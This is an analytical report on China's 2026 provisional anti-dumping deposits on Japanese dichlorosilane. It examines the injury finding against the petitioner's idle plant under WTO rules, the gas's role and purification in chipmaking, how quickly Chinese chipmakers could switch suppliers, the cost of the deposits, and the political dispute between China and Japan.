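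This pattern is typical of a new plant with high fixed costs. If a plant costs 10 million yuan a year to own and keep running, that is 1,000 yuan a kilogram when it makes 10 tonnes and 100 yuan when it makes 100 tonnes. The company loses a lot on each kilogram at first, even if its selling price is reasonable, and the loss shrinks as it finds customers.

The petitioner's stocks reached two and a half times their 2022 level by the end of 2024, which the ministry called a large backlog. But sales grew much faster, so stocks fell by about 60% relative to sales. The annex is also inconsistent about cash flow. According to its summary, the petitioner began the period with a cash outflow, but the data table shows an inflow for 2022.

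### A plant larger than the market

According to 东方财富网, the petitioner can make 500 tonnes of DCS a year and plans to expand to 850 tonnes. The broker 国信证券 (2023) also refers to an existing 500-tonne DCS project. China used 446 tonnes in 2024. Even if the petitioner had supplied every Chinese customer, about a tenth of its capacity would have gone unused that year, and about a third in 2022.

The petitioner's reported capacity of 500 tonnes is plausible, although the ministry does not publish the figure. The ministry's ranges for the petitioner's share of Chinese output, combined with the output index, imply that the petitioner produced between 10 and 12 tonnes in 2022. Its ranges for the yearly change in the plant's operating rate imply that this output used between 1.4% and 2.4% of capacity. Capacity must therefore be between about 410 and 810 tonnes. A 500-tonne plant would have run at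 about 2% of capacity in 2022 and between 20% and 24% in 2024.

The same method gives an estimate of 47 to 60 tonnes for the petitioner's sales in China in 2024. If the petitioner had also made all of the Japanese companies' sales there, it would have sold about 350 tonnes and used about 70% of its capacity. Imports can therefore account for much of the idle capacity in 2024, but a large part of it would have been idle even without them. The petitioner also could not have won all of those orders immediately, since chipmakers test a new supplier's gas before using it.

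The petitioner also made far more DCS than it sold in China. In the second half of 2024 it produced between 82 and 96 tonnes but sold only 20 to 26 tonnes to Chinese customers, and its stocks nearly doubled. Its parent company, 三孚股份, says in its *2025年年度报告* (2026) that it generally produces to order. The rise in stocks is too small to account for all the extra gas, so the rest may have gone to customers abroad or into other products. The ministry does not say where it went. If the petitioner made more than it could sell, its stocks would have grown even without Japanese competition.

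Competition from suppliers in other countries may also have caused the injury. In the ministry's figures, Japan, the petitioner and the output of other Chinese producers do not account for 55 to 86 tonnes of the DCS that China used in 2024. That amount is about as large as the petitioner's sales in China, or larger. Some of it may have come from stocks, but much of it was probably imported from countries outside the investigation. The ministry gives neither the volume nor the price of those imports.

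In a single sentence, the ministry says there is no evidence that the injury was caused by imports sold at undumped prices, restrictive trade practices, changes in consumption, substitutes, technology, exports, the condition of the Chinese product or events beyond anyone's control. It does not mention excess capacity or start-up costs. Elsewhere it notes that the plant ran far below the planned level, but it attributes this to the imports without asking whether the plant was too big for the market. The ministry therefore does not separate the effect of excess capacity from the effect of Japanese imports.

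### How much of the loss lower prices could explain

As a rough estimate from the published figures, the petitioner would have earned at most about 1.9 million yuan more in 2024 if it had sold the same amount in China at its 2022 price. Its price fell by at most 31 yuan a kilogram between 2022 and 2024, and it sold at most 60 tonnes in China in 2024.

The size of the loss is secret, but the ministry published enough to estimate it as a share of the company's investment. The index for the negative return on investment rose from 100 in 2022 to 115 in 2023, which the ministry says was a change of 0.87 percentage points. The return was therefore about −5.8% in 2022 and, with the index at 117, about −6.8% in 2024.

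If the petitioner had invested 100 million yuan in DCS, and the ministry calculated the return by dividing pre-tax profit by that sum, the company lost about 6.8 million yuan in 2024. The fall in its prices would explain just over a quarter of that loss. Lower prices could explain the whole loss only if the investment was below roughly 28 million yuan, which seems low for a plant of this kind. For comparison, 国信证券 reports that the petitioner planned to spend 230 million yuan on a 500-tonne plant for a related gas and on more equipment for filling DCS containers.

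This estimate leaves out sales the petitioner lost to Japanese suppliers. It also uses the petitioner's 2022 prices as its baseline, although dumping may already have held them down by then.

### WTO rules on price effects and other causes

Article 3 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement requires an investigator to base a finding of injury on positive evidence. The investigator must objectively examine the volume of dumped imports and their effects on domestic prices and producers.

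Under Article 3.2, imports can affect domestic prices by undercutting them, pushing them down (price depression) or preventing increases that would otherwise have happened (price suppression). The ministry could not find undercutting, because Japanese DCS was the more expensive product, but it did find price depression. In the dispute over American electrical steel, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that an investigator must consider whether imports explain a fall in domestic prices, rather than just whether prices fell while the imports were arriving.

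The investigator must also consider whether dumped imports rose significantly, either in absolute terms or relative to production or consumption. In the DCS case, they rose modestly between 2022 and 2024 but fell relative to both production and consumption. This weakens the ministry's case, but no single factor is decisive.

Article 3.4 lists the economic indicators an investigator has to evaluate, including sales, profits, market share, use of capacity, inventories and employment. An investigator can find injury even if some indicators are positive, but has to explain why the negative ones outweigh them. In this case, the petitioner's output per worker rose more than tenfold from 2022 to 2024, and the ministry found no evidence that the company had trouble raising money.

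Article 3.5 requires an investigator to examine other known causes of injury and, like Chinese law, forbids blaming imports for harm those causes did. In a 2001 ruling on American duties against Japanese hot-rolled steel, the Appellate Body said this requires separating and distinguishing the effects of the different causes. An investigator must do more than assert that imports were responsible, but does not have to put an exact figure on each cause's effect.

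Excess capacity is not among the examples in Article 3.5, but the list is open-ended. Whether it was a "known" cause is harder to settle. The annex gives no sign that the Japanese companies raised it, so the ministry could argue that it did not have to look for causes nobody had put forward. That argument would be hard to defend here, because officials inspected the petitioner in April 2026, the company reported its capacity and operating rate, and the ministry itself discussed the idle plant in the ruling.

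### The ruling on China's stainless steel duties

Japan has already won a WTO case against China on similar questions (DS601). In July 2019 China imposed anti-dumping duties on stainless steel slabs, coils and plates from Japan, the European Union, South Korea and Indonesia. The rates on Japanese products were 18.1% to 29.0%. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) estimated that the duties cut Japanese sales by 5.6 billion yen a year. Japan requested a panel in August 2021, and the panel reported in June 2023.

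The WTO panel found that the Chinese ministry had compared prices improperly by combining slabs, coils and plates, although slabs are a raw material for the other two. China replied that it had only compared price trends. The panel rejected this because an average price can move when the mix of products changes, even if no individual price does.

The problem is smaller here because DCS is a single chemical, but it is sold in both large and small containers, and the ministry relied on average prices. If the petitioner began selling more gas in cheaper bulk containers in late 2024, its average price could have fallen without any price cut. Japanese exporters would have a stronger case if they could show such a shift.

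Japan also argued in the steel case that its products were consistently more expensive than the Chinese ones, and that the ministry had failed to explain how they could have depressed Chinese prices. The panel did not rule on this argument because it had already found the price comparison invalid. Its report therefore does not settle whether the Japanese DCS price could have held down Chinese prices.

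The panel's treatment of capacity is closer to the DCS case. Chinese steelmakers were using 76% to 86% of their capacity, and the rate was generally rising. The ministry said that capacity "was not effectively released" but gave no benchmark for effective use, and the panel found this explanation inadequate. The panel made the same criticism of the ministry's claim that stocks were high.

In the DCS ruling, the ministry again wrote that capacity could not be used effectively, this time referring to the operating rate planned for the project. It did not publish that rate or explain whether the plan was realistic. With about four fifths of the plant idle, the ministry could easily show that capacity was underused, but it would be much harder to show that Japanese imports were the main reason.

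Other parts of the panel's reasoning help China. The panel accepted that producers can be injured while their sales grow. It rejected Japan's complaint about sales volumes because the ministry had acknowledged the growth and weighed it against the negative indicators. The ministry did much the same for DCS, so Japan's falling market share alone probably would not overturn the finding.

The WTO panel also found that the ministry had not objectively examined or adequately explained the effect on the steelmakers of rising nickel prices, which increased the cost of making stainless steel. Japan lost on two similar arguments, about an earlier fall in nickel prices and the cost of stricter environmental standards, so an exporter cannot win simply by naming another possible cause. In the DCS ruling, however, the ministry did not discuss excess capacity as a cause at all, whereas it had at least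 discussed nickel prices in the steel case.

The panel in the steel case recommended that China bring its duties into line with the agreement. China did not appeal, and the WTO adopted the report in July 2023, according to METI's *Cumulative Provisions in the Anti-Dumping Agreement*. Mitchell and Prusa described causality and price effects as recurring issues for China when writing about an earlier dispute over its duties on American cars.

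### The best defence of the finding

The ministry need only show that dumping itself caused material injury, after setting aside the harm from other causes. It does not have to show that Japanese imports were the only or largest cause of the petitioner's losses. A company already losing money on an idle plant may be especially vulnerable to low prices.

Building a plant ahead of demand can also be sensible. Chinese demand grew by a third in two years, reaching an annual rate of about 490 tonnes by early 2025. A chemical company cannot easily add capacity a few tonnes at a time, and a new supplier must assure chipmakers it can deliver enough gas. 科工力量 argues that low Japanese prices deprived Chinese producers of the profits they needed for research, customer testing and expansion just as they were entering the market.

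The most important argument is about what prices would have been without dumping. The estimate above compares the petitioner's 2024 price with its 2022 price. But according to the petitioner's market survey, Japanese gas cost nearly twice as much in Japan as in China in 2024. If Japanese companies had charged fair prices in China, the petitioner might have been able to charge far more than it ever did.

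If the Japanese companies had charged 350 yuan per kilogram in China instead of 223, and the petitioner had kept the same percentage discount, its price could have been up to about 120 yuan higher. On sales of up to 60 tonnes, that would have brought in as much as 7.2 million yuan more, enough to cover the 6.8 million yuan loss in the earlier example. The gain would be smaller if the petitioner's actual price was well below 210 yuan, or if the Japanese companies had lowered their prices at home and raised them only slightly in China.

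This is a good argument, but it concerns price suppression, and the ministry found only price depression. To rely on it, the ministry would have to show in the final ruling that the petitioner could have charged more. It would also have to address competition from other Chinese producers and from suppliers in other countries, which might have kept prices low anyway.

The ministry found material injury to an existing industry. It could instead have found that the imports materially obstructed the setting up of a new one, which arguably fits a company whose plant was running at about 2% of capacity in 2022. Even in its report for 2025, 三孚股份 said that Chinese-made DCS was still relatively scarce and that its own product was gradually reaching the market at scale. Treating the industry as already established makes it more important to separate ordinary start-up losses from losses caused by dumping.

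On the published evidence, Japanese prices probably reduced what the petitioner could earn, but the ministry has not shown that they caused most of its losses. The ministry could test this before the final ruling by recalculating the petitioner's results at a realistic operating rate for a new plant, first with the prices the company received and then with the prices it could have charged if the Japanese gas had not been dumped. If the company would have made heavy losses in both cases, the size of the plant was the main problem, but if it would have broken even at the higher prices, the ministry would have a much stronger case.

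## Whether Chinese chipmakers can replace the Japanese gas, and at what cost

The petitioner's idle plant weakens the injury finding, but it also makes China less dependent on Japan. In principle, the petitioner could replace all the DCS that Japan sells to China. The main obstacle is qualification, the tests a chipmaker runs before it uses a new supplier's material in production. In the meantime, chipmakers can afford to keep buying from Japan, because even a 99.2% deposit is tiny compared with a large chip company's revenue.

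### What DCS does in a chip factory

According to the ministry, chipmakers use DCS to make films including silicon nitride, silicon oxide, silicon carbide, polysilicon (silicon made of many small crystals) and epitaxial silicon, which continues the crystal structure of the wafer beneath it.

To make silicon nitride, a chipmaker typically loads 100 or more wafers into a furnace, heats them to between 700 and 800°C and pumps the pressure down to less than a thousandth of an atmosphere. DCS and ammonia then flow between the wafers and react on their surfaces:

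3 SiH2Cl2 + 4 NH3 → Si3N4 + 6 HCl + 6 H2

The nitride stays on the wafer, and pumps remove the hydrogen chloride and hydrogen. Operators feed in more ammonia than the reaction requires. The surplus combines with the hydrogen chloride to form ammonium chloride, a white powder that can block the exhaust pipes unless they are kept hot. At low pressure the gases spread between the wafers faster than they react, so the film grows to almost the same thickness on every wafer and covers the walls of narrow trenches.

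Silicon nitride is dense and resists many chemicals. It can protect the layer below during etching, mark where polishing should stop, or insulate the sides of a transistor's gate. In many flash memory chips, a thin nitride layer also holds the electric charge that stores the data.

Each wafer needs very little gas. A nitride film 100 nanometres thick on both sides of a 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 0.04 grams and takes about 0.09 grams of DCS. Even if nine tenths of the gas were wasted, the film would need less than a gram, worth about 0.2 yuan at the 2024 price of Japanese DCS in China. A finished wafer goes through many such steps, but the gas is still a very small part of its cost.

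For epitaxial silicon, the chipmaker passes DCS over the wafer in hydrogen, at around 1,000°C for a plain silicon layer and at lower temperatures for some transistor layers that also contain germanium. The overall reaction is:

SiH2Cl2 → Si + 2 HCl

The hydrogen chloride removes stray silicon from areas covered by oxide or nitride, so under the right conditions new crystal grows only where the wafer is bare. Chipmakers use this selective growth to build parts of transistors.

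Chemical companies also use DCS to make other silicon compounds, including polysilazanes, liquids that chipmakers can spread over a wafer and bake into an insulating film. The petitioner's parent is building a plant for spin-on dielectrics, the general class of such liquids, according to 三孚股份's record of an investor briefing, *关于2026年第三季度业绩说明会召开情况的公告* (2026). The plant is designed to make 200 tonnes a year, with 40 in the first phase. If the product is a polysilazane, the group could eventually use some of its own DCS there.

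### How producers make and purify the gas

Japanese and Chinese producers mainly use the same two methods, according to the ministry. In the first, a producer passes trichlorosilane over a catalyst, which rearranges the hydrogen and chlorine atoms:

2 SiHCl3 ⇌ SiH2Cl2 + SiCl4

The reaction stops well short of completion, so the producer distils off the DCS and feeds the unreacted trichlorosilane back into the reaction. Each kilogram of DCS uses about 2.7 kilograms of trichlorosilane and leaves 1.7 kilograms of silicon tetrachloride, which the producer has to sell, recycle or treat. This process suits a group such as 三孚股份, which also sells silicon tetrachloride to optical fibre makers.

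The second method starts at a polysilicon factory, where trichlorosilane and hydrogen react on hot silicon rods. The exhaust contains some DCS, which the producer separates and purifies. The ministry found no evidence that the production method by itself makes the Chinese gas different from the Japanese gas. That is plausible, since the quality of the gas depends heavily on purification.

Boron, phosphorus and arsenic are particularly harmful impurities because chipmakers deliberately add tiny amounts of them to control how silicon conducts electricity. Boron is hard to remove by distillation because boron trichloride boils at about 12.5°C, close to DCS's boiling point of about 8°C. Metals such as iron and copper can make transistors leak current. Water reacts with DCS to form solid particles and corrosive hydrogen chloride. Traces of other chlorosilanes, the family of silicon, hydrogen and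 chlorine compounds that includes DCS, can change how fast a film grows.

The ruling's purity threshold of 99% allows up to 10,000 parts per million of impurities. Gas of "6N" grade is 99.9999% pure and contains no more than one part per million. Even with 6N gas, a chipmaker needs separate limits for each impurity, and evidence that every delivery meets them, because some impurities can do more harm than others. A lightly doped silicon layer might be designed to contain 10¹⁵ boron atoms per cubic centimetre, or about 20 for every billion silicon atoms. If the gas contained one part per million of boron, and all of it entered the crystal, the layer would receive about 50 times that amount. The same amount of nitrogen in the gas might do little harm.

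### Whether another gas could replace DCS

Chipmakers can make many of the same films from other silicon gases, but they can't simply connect a different cylinder to the same machine.

| Gas | Where it can replace DCS | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Silane (SiH4) | Polysilicon, and nitride made with a plasma at lower temperatures | Less even nitride in batch furnaces, and no chlorine for selective growth |
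| Trichlorosilane (SiHCl3) | Thick epitaxial layers over a whole wafer | Usually needs higher temperatures |
| Silicon tetrachloride (SiCl4) | Some thick epitaxial layers | Needs higher temperatures still |
| Hexachlorodisilane (Si2Cl6) | Nitride at lower temperatures than DCS allows | Usually costs more and needs a new recipe |

Chipmakers must limit heat late in production, because it can spread the added boron or phosphorus beyond where they put it. A nitride film made from silane in a plasma also contains more hydrogen than one made from DCS in a furnace, so it etches and ages differently. A chipmaker designing a new process can choose among these gases, but for a process already in production, switching gases is a bigger change than switching DCS suppliers.

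The number of deposited layers in a chip is a poor guide to how much DCS its maker uses. Manufacturers usually build the tall stacks of oxide and nitride in modern flash memory with plasma and silane, and use DCS for other films in the same chip. The Next Web's *China put a 99.2% duty on a chemical chip fabs need* (2026) says, without citing a source, that memory makers are among the heaviest users of DCS because memory chips have far more deposited layers than logic chips.

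### The dispute over whether the two products are alike

The ministry may count the petitioner's losses as injury only if Chinese DCS is a "like product", meaning one identical to the import or, if there is none, the one with the most similar characteristics. Shin-Etsu, Air Liquide Japan and its affiliates told the ministry that differences in quality and customer relations made the two hard to compare. They said that their gas was high-quality, reliable and used in advanced chips, and that customers had tested its purity and stability of supply over long periods and had come to trust them. They acknowledged that they did not know their chipmaking customers' detailed production results.

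The ministry rejected the argument for four reasons. The exporters had filed no documents on quality or reliability. Several customers bought both Japanese and Chinese gas. The petitioner's customers worked in many areas of the chip industry and accepted the quality of its gas. The ministry also said that a customer's approval process does not decide whether two products are alike.

The lack of documents weakens the exporters' case. Chipmakers keep their production results secret, so a gas supplier may well not know how its product affects the share of chips that work. But suppliers of chip gases routinely test what they ship and give customers a certificate listing the impurities. Shin-Etsu and Air Liquide Japan could have submitted these certificates in confidence, along with their customers' purity requirements.

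The ministry's evidence that customers buy both products does not settle whether one can replace the other. A chipmaker might buy both for different purposes, using Chinese gas for a nitride layer that it later strips off and Japanese gas for the silicon crystal in its transistors. The petitioner supplied quality data that the ministry considered proof of competition, but the ministry has not published the measurements. It also lists no chipmaker among the companies that registered or answered a questionnaire, so its evidence about customers comes mainly from the petitioner, which has an interest in the outcome.

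Even so, the ministry is probably right that the two products are legally alike. They don't have to be equally good, and they share the same molecule, general uses and some customers. If the Japanese gas is better, that matters more for the injury finding, because a price cut on gas for advanced transistors would put less pressure on a company that sells gas mainly for simpler films. The ministry could resolve this by asking a few large customers how much of each product they use, for which films, and whether they have ever replaced one with the other.

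### Evidence on purity and on how long qualification takes

Some outside reporting supports the petitioner on quality. TrendForce's *China Opens Anti-Dumping Investigation into Key Chip Material Dichlorosilane from Japan* (2026) cites EE Times China as reporting that the petitioner and another Chinese company, Yoke Technology, have produced DCS of 6N purity or better, and that large Chinese chipmakers have approved it. The article doesn't name the chipmakers or the films involved, or give limits for individual impurities. It shows that Chinese DCS has passed some demanding tests, but not that it is ready for every use.

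The petitioner's sales are stronger evidence, because chipmakers would not keep buying a gas that ruined their wafers. Its share of the Chinese market rose from below 5% in 2022 to between 13% and 18% in the first half of 2025. Japanese companies may still lead at the highest purities. Fortune's *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Japan as the leading producer of ultrapure DCS for chips in a highly competitive world market. The size of the lead is unclear. According to The Next Web, market research summaries put Japan's share of world supply at between under a tenth and three quarters, and none cites a primary source.

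The Next Web also says that changing supplier takes months of qualification work, and 科工力量 says that it usually takes a fairly long time. Neither gives a source, but the steps involved make months a reasonable minimum. A chipmaker first analyses sample cylinders, deposits films on test wafers, and measures thickness, stress and contamination. If the results are good, it makes some chips with the new gas and some with the old, and compares how many work. A wafer often takes two or three months to pass through a factory, so a single comparison of finished chips takes at least that long. The chipmaker will usually also inspect the supplier's plant and test gas from several production batches. Customers that make cars or medical devices may also insist on approving the change.

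A company can make a gas in quantity well before chipmakers will accept it. When Heyuan Gas (和远气体) answered investors' questions in July 2026, it was already selling high-purity silane in bulk to the solar and battery industries. But no semiconductor customer had yet qualified its silane or its tungsten hexafluoride, another chipmaking gas (和远气体, 2026). This is only a rough guide to how quickly Chinese suppliers could replace Japanese dichlorosilane, because the products are different and Heyuan's difficulties may be its own.

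The petitioner's growth suggests that fully replacing the Japanese gas would take years. Based on the ministry's ranges, the petitioner sold an estimated 47 to 60 tonnes in China in 2024, up 21 to 27 tonnes from 2023. If it kept adding that much every year, it would need more than a decade to replace the 293 tonnes that Japan supplied in 2024, even if total demand stopped growing. At three times that pace, it would need about four or five years, and an anti-dumping duty normally lasts no more than five years.

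That calculation probably underestimates how fast chipmakers could switch. Before September 2026, they had little financial reason to qualify more Chinese gas. A chipmaker that has approved the gas for one film can often approve it for others more quickly, and several large chipmakers could finish their tests in the same year.

### Chinese capacity

Physical capacity is a much smaller problem. The petitioner's idle capacity, about 400 tonnes a year in the first half of 2025, exceeds all the DCS that China imported from Japan in 2024. More Chinese capacity is on the way.

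| Company | Tonnes a year | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Petitioner, existing plant | 500 | Selling at commercial scale in November 2026 |
| Petitioner, planned expansion | 350 more | Not on the parent's November list of projects under construction |
| Jinhong Gas | 200 | Trial production finished by September 2026, customer qualification still ahead |
| Heyuan Gas | Not given | In trial production in the first half of 2026 |

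The petitioner's planned expansion to 850 tonnes, which 东方财富网 reported in September, looks uncertain. Two months later 三孚股份 still put its electronic-grade DCS capacity at 500 tonnes. It told investors that its planned expansions in silicon and potassium products were largely complete, and the only projects it listed as under construction were the spin-on dielectric plant and a plant for allyl chloride, an unrelated chemical. The group may still build the extra 350 tonnes, but it had little reason to hurry with so much of its existing plant idle.

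Jinhong Gas (金宏气体) is further along. It said on 8 January 2026, the day after the ministry opened the case, that its DCS had entered trial production. It had finished the trials by 10 September, according to 第一财经's *金宏气体：电子级二氯二氢硅已完成试生产，年产能200吨* (2026), and said it would push ahead with testing and qualification at chip customers. The company had already mentioned customer tests in January, but eight months later there had been no announcement that any customer had approved the gas.

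Heyuan Gas hoped to reach stable production and begin qualification and sales in the first half of 2026. It argued in its half-year report that the investigation and China's January export ban would make chipmakers worry about interruptions to foreign supplies, and so speed up their tests of local products. Heyuan benefits if investors believe this, but the reasoning makes sense, because a chipmaker that fears a political dispute has a reason to qualify a second supplier even if the deposits cost it little.

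If chipmakers relied on the petitioner alone, an accident or a contaminated batch at a single plant could interrupt supplies to most of the country. A careful chipmaker would want at least two approved suppliers, which could be Chinese, Japanese or from a third country. The deposit does not apply to gas made outside Japan, so chipmakers that already use some can probably increase those orders faster than they can qualify a new supplier.

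### What has happened since September

The first visible reaction was on the stock market, where shares in the petitioner's parent and another chemical company, 新安股份, rose by the exchange's daily limit on 8 September, according to 东方财富网. Investors evidently expected Chinese suppliers to gain, but share prices don't show what chipmakers were ordering. Li (2026), in *China's up to 99.2% anti-dumping duty on Japan DCS*, likewise wrote that the measure could speed up the move to Chinese suppliers.

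三孚股份 is the company best placed to report a change. At its briefing on 9 November, two months after the deposits began, it said that the number of customers for its electronic gases was gradually rising and that it was selling DCS at scale, but it gave no figures for new orders, prices or output. It had described its DCS sales in similar terms before the ruling, so the November statement is weak evidence that customers have switched because of the deposits.

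The effects may also be slow to appear, because the ministry opened the case eight months before it imposed the deposits, which gave chipmakers time to order extra cylinders. The gas is toxic and flammable, so safety rules limit how much they can store. Official trade statistics will be little help in measuring the effects, because they do not show DCS separately.

A rise in the price of DCS would not prove that the deposits caused it. Prices of chip materials were already rising in the summer, according to *Semiconductor material prices surge across silicon wafers, specialty gases and advanced packaging* (Chen, 2026), which attributes the increases to demand for advanced chips, higher energy costs from the conflict in the Middle East, and Chinese controls on mineral exports. The article mentions wafers, helium and tungsten hexafluoride, among other materials, but not DCS. To isolate the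 effect of the deposits, one would have to compare the price of Japanese DCS in China with its price in South Korea or Taiwan.

### What the deposits cost chipmakers

If importers bought as much Japanese DCS as in 2024, at the same price, they would have to deposit 60 to 73 million yuan a year, depending on which companies supplied it.

| Deposits on a year's imports (million yuan) | All at 99.2% | All at 80.8% |
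|---|---|---|
| Value of the gas | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Anti-dumping part | 64.8 | 52.7 |
| VAT at 13% on that part | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Total deposit | 73.2 | 59.6 |

At the petition's exchange rate of about 7.12 yuan to the dollar, the totals are $10.3 million and $8.4 million. Both are probably a little high, because the calculation uses the price chipmakers paid in 2024 instead of the value on arrival, which is normally lower.

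The deposits are small in total for the chip industry. CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (the main working memory in computers and phones), had revenue of about 24 billion yuan in 2024. If it had bought all the Japanese DCS sold in China and paid all the deposits itself, they would have cost about 0.3% of that revenue. Many companies use the gas, so CXMT's actual share must be much smaller.

The permanent cost may be lower still, because importers can recover some or all of the money. If imports continued at the 2024 rate, importers would deposit about 24 million yuan over four months. If the ministry then dropped the case and customs immediately refunded everything, they would lose only the use of the money, worth about 200,000 yuan at 5% annual interest. If China instead turned the whole deposit into duty, they would lose about 22 million yuan, assuming they could offset the VAT part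 against the tax they collect on their own sales, as Chinese businesses normally can.

Prices suggest that the 99.2% deposit will not stop imports as effectively as a licence requirement, although The Next Web argues that it will and calls the rate "close to prohibitive". A duty of 99.2% would raise the cost of a kilogram of Japanese gas from 223 yuan to about 444. That is roughly what chipmakers in Japan already pay: the average price there was about 432 yuan in 2024, according to the third-party market survey that the petitioner filed. Chinese chipmakers bought 265 tonnes of Japanese gas at 323 yuan a kilogram in 2022, when few could have used Chinese gas instead. Buyers without an approved Chinese supplier will most likely pay the duty, but those with one have a strong reason to switch, since the petitioner charged less than about 210 yuan in 2024.

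A factory that uses 10 tonnes of Japanese DCS a year would pay 2.23 million yuan for the gas, and a duty of 99.2% would add 2.21 million. If a wafer is worth 20,000 yuan and a furnace holds 100 of them, one load ruined by impure gas would cost the factory 2 million yuan, almost as much as the year's duty. It would be foolish to rush tests of Chinese gas to avoid the duty, but the saving would recur every year, so the factory has good reason to begin testing.

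科工力量 expects new and expanded production lines to choose Chinese gas first, while established factories stay with their longtime Japanese suppliers. That is likely, because a new line has to test its gases anyway. The Japanese share of the market could therefore keep falling even if no existing line changes supplier, as long as most of the growth in demand comes from new lines.

Chinese suppliers could also raise their prices. The chipmakers that pressed the petitioner to match Japanese prices have lost much of their bargaining power, since the Japanese gas now costs about twice as much with the deposit included. An increase of 50 yuan a kilogram on 100 tonnes of Chinese gas would cost buyers 5 million yuan a year, which estimates of the deposits would not include. The petitioner may not raise prices for now, because it needs orders for its large idle plant and Jinhong is preparing to compete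 with it.

These sums are too small to change the price of memory chips noticeably. Higher DCS costs in China could eventually reach European buyers through memory prices, as The Next Web suggests, but 73 million yuan spread across all the chips made in China with Japanese DCS would be very small compared with ordinary swings in those prices. A shortage would be far more serious, because a factory that runs out of an approved gas may have to stop a production line. The deposits are less likely to cause a shortage than an export ban would be, since importers may still buy as much Japanese gas as they want.

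The connection with AI chips is indirect. AI systems need logic and memory chips, and chipmakers use DCS in both. The broker Everbright Securities said in a comment carried by 东方财富网 that demand for computing power is enlarging the market for semiconductor materials. Chen (2026), in *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan*, describes Chinese companies investing in advanced chip materials. Neither article measures how much DCS goes into AI chips or shows that the deposits have delayed any, and the small cost of the gas makes a large effect unlikely unless supplies run short.

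### What the Japanese companies could lose

Japanese suppliers could lose at most about $9 million in yearly sales, at the prices Chinese customers paid in 2024. Even if Shin-Etsu had supplied all of the Japanese DCS sold in China, the loss would be less than 0.1% of its group sales of around 2.5 trillion yen a year. The ministry does not publish each company's share of the trade. After the ruling, Tokyo was studying the possible effects on Japanese companies, according to Fortune.

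Denal Silane, a joint venture between the Japanese chemical company Denka and Air Liquide, is a much smaller business, and the loss could hurt it more. If the importer is the related company that resells Air Liquide Japan's gas in China, the exporter's own group would also have to pay the deposits first and then decide how much to recover from customers.

A Japanese exporter could absorb the charge by cutting its price. With a duty of 99.2%, it would have to sell the gas for about 50 yuan to keep a Chinese customer's total cost at 100 yuan. The cut would also widen the gap between its prices in China and Japan, which could lead to a higher duty in a later review. The exporter would be better off raising its price in China under an agreement with the ministry, if the ministry accepted one. Chipmakers would still pay more, but the extra money would go to the exporter instead of Chinese customs.

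Japanese producers could also sell more of their gas elsewhere. The Next Web says this could make DCS cheaper for factories in Europe, Taiwan and the United States, but notes that nobody has published figures. Factories that don't already use the Japanese gas would have to qualify it too, so the producers could not redirect nearly 300 tonnes immediately.

The Japanese companies may suffer more from losing their position with Chinese chipmakers than from losing a few months of sales. Their long record as approved suppliers has protected them from cheaper competitors. If the deposits lead a chipmaker to test and approve Chinese gas, that approval will remain valid even after the deposits are refunded or a duty ends, and the Japanese supplier will have to compete with the Chinese one on price.

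## Japan's protest and the case for a political motive

Japan protested against the deposits on 8 September 2026, the day they took effect. Much of the press coverage treated them as part of a campaign of economic pressure that China began after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke about Taiwan in November 2025. The timing of the case gives that view some support, but it is stronger evidence that politics influenced the day China opened the case than that politics was the reason for opening it.

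### The protest in Tokyo

Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, the government's main spokesperson, told a press conference that Japan had "strongly protested the measures and requested their withdrawal", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges China to Withdraw Antidumping Measures*. He said the government would examine the impact and take appropriate steps to prevent undue disruption to business, but did not specify any. In the remarks Jiji carried, he did not accuse China of acting for political reasons or dispute the ministry's calculations.

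The same day, industry minister Ryosei Akazawa said that China's controls on dual-use exports "targeting only Japan" go against international trade practice, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures*. The same objection would be weak against the deposits. An anti-dumping charge normally applies only to countries whose companies the investigator has found to be dumping, so a case against a single country is legal.

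Tokyo had answered the January export ban in more detail. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), from 9 January, the minister called the ban "completely unacceptable and extremely regrettable". Akazawa said Japan had protested through several channels on the day China announced it, and promised to coordinate with the United States and the G7. The minister also cited funding in two budgets for securing important minerals and finding new suppliers. Such spending does little for the DCS exporters, because they risk losing customers in China rather than supplies.

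As of early December, there is no public sign that Japan has gone beyond protesting the deposits, for example by requesting talks at the WTO or retaliating. There is also no sign of a separate foreign ministry statement about them.

### China's justification

China says it opened the case because its industry applied for it, and that it then followed Chinese law and WTO rules. The ministry's spokesperson added that China uses trade remedies with "prudence and restraint", according to Xinhua, and promised to protect the rights of all parties, but did not mention Taiwan in the statement.

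Chinese officials have been much more open about the export controls. Asked on 7 January about the previous day's ban, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that Takaichi's remarks amounted to a threat of force against China and urged Japan to withdraw them, according to Geopolitechs' *China Launches Anti-Dumping Investigation into Japanese Semiconductor Materials Used in Chip Manufacturing*. In October Mao said the controls aimed to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and any attempt to acquire nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

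The ministry would have kept quiet about Taiwan in the DCS case whatever its motive, so its silence does not show that the case is free of politics. Anti-dumping law does not allow duties over a diplomatic quarrel, and an official who mentioned one would help Japan argue that the investigation was not objective.

China's claim of restraint is open to question. The ministry could have set the deposits below the dumping margin, but it chose the maximum. The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement allows provisional measures only if the investigator judges them necessary to prevent injury during the investigation. In the annex to its ruling, the ministry finds dumping and injury but does not explain why the petitioner needed protection before the final ruling. In the latest half-year the ministry examined, the petitioner's loss was 26% smaller than a year earlier.

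### The dispute between China and Japan

On 7 November 2025 Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. In such a situation, Japanese law allows the armed forces to help defend another country even if nobody has attacked Japan. Takaichi was the first sitting prime minister to give a specific example, according to *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026). China, which claims Taiwan as its own territory, reacted angrily. Over the following year it reimposed a ban on Japanese seafood, told tourists not to visit Japan and restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics.

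| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | Takaichi speaks about Taiwan in parliament |
| 8 December 2025 | The petitioner applies for the DCS investigation |
| 6 January 2026 | China bans dual-use exports for Japanese military purposes |
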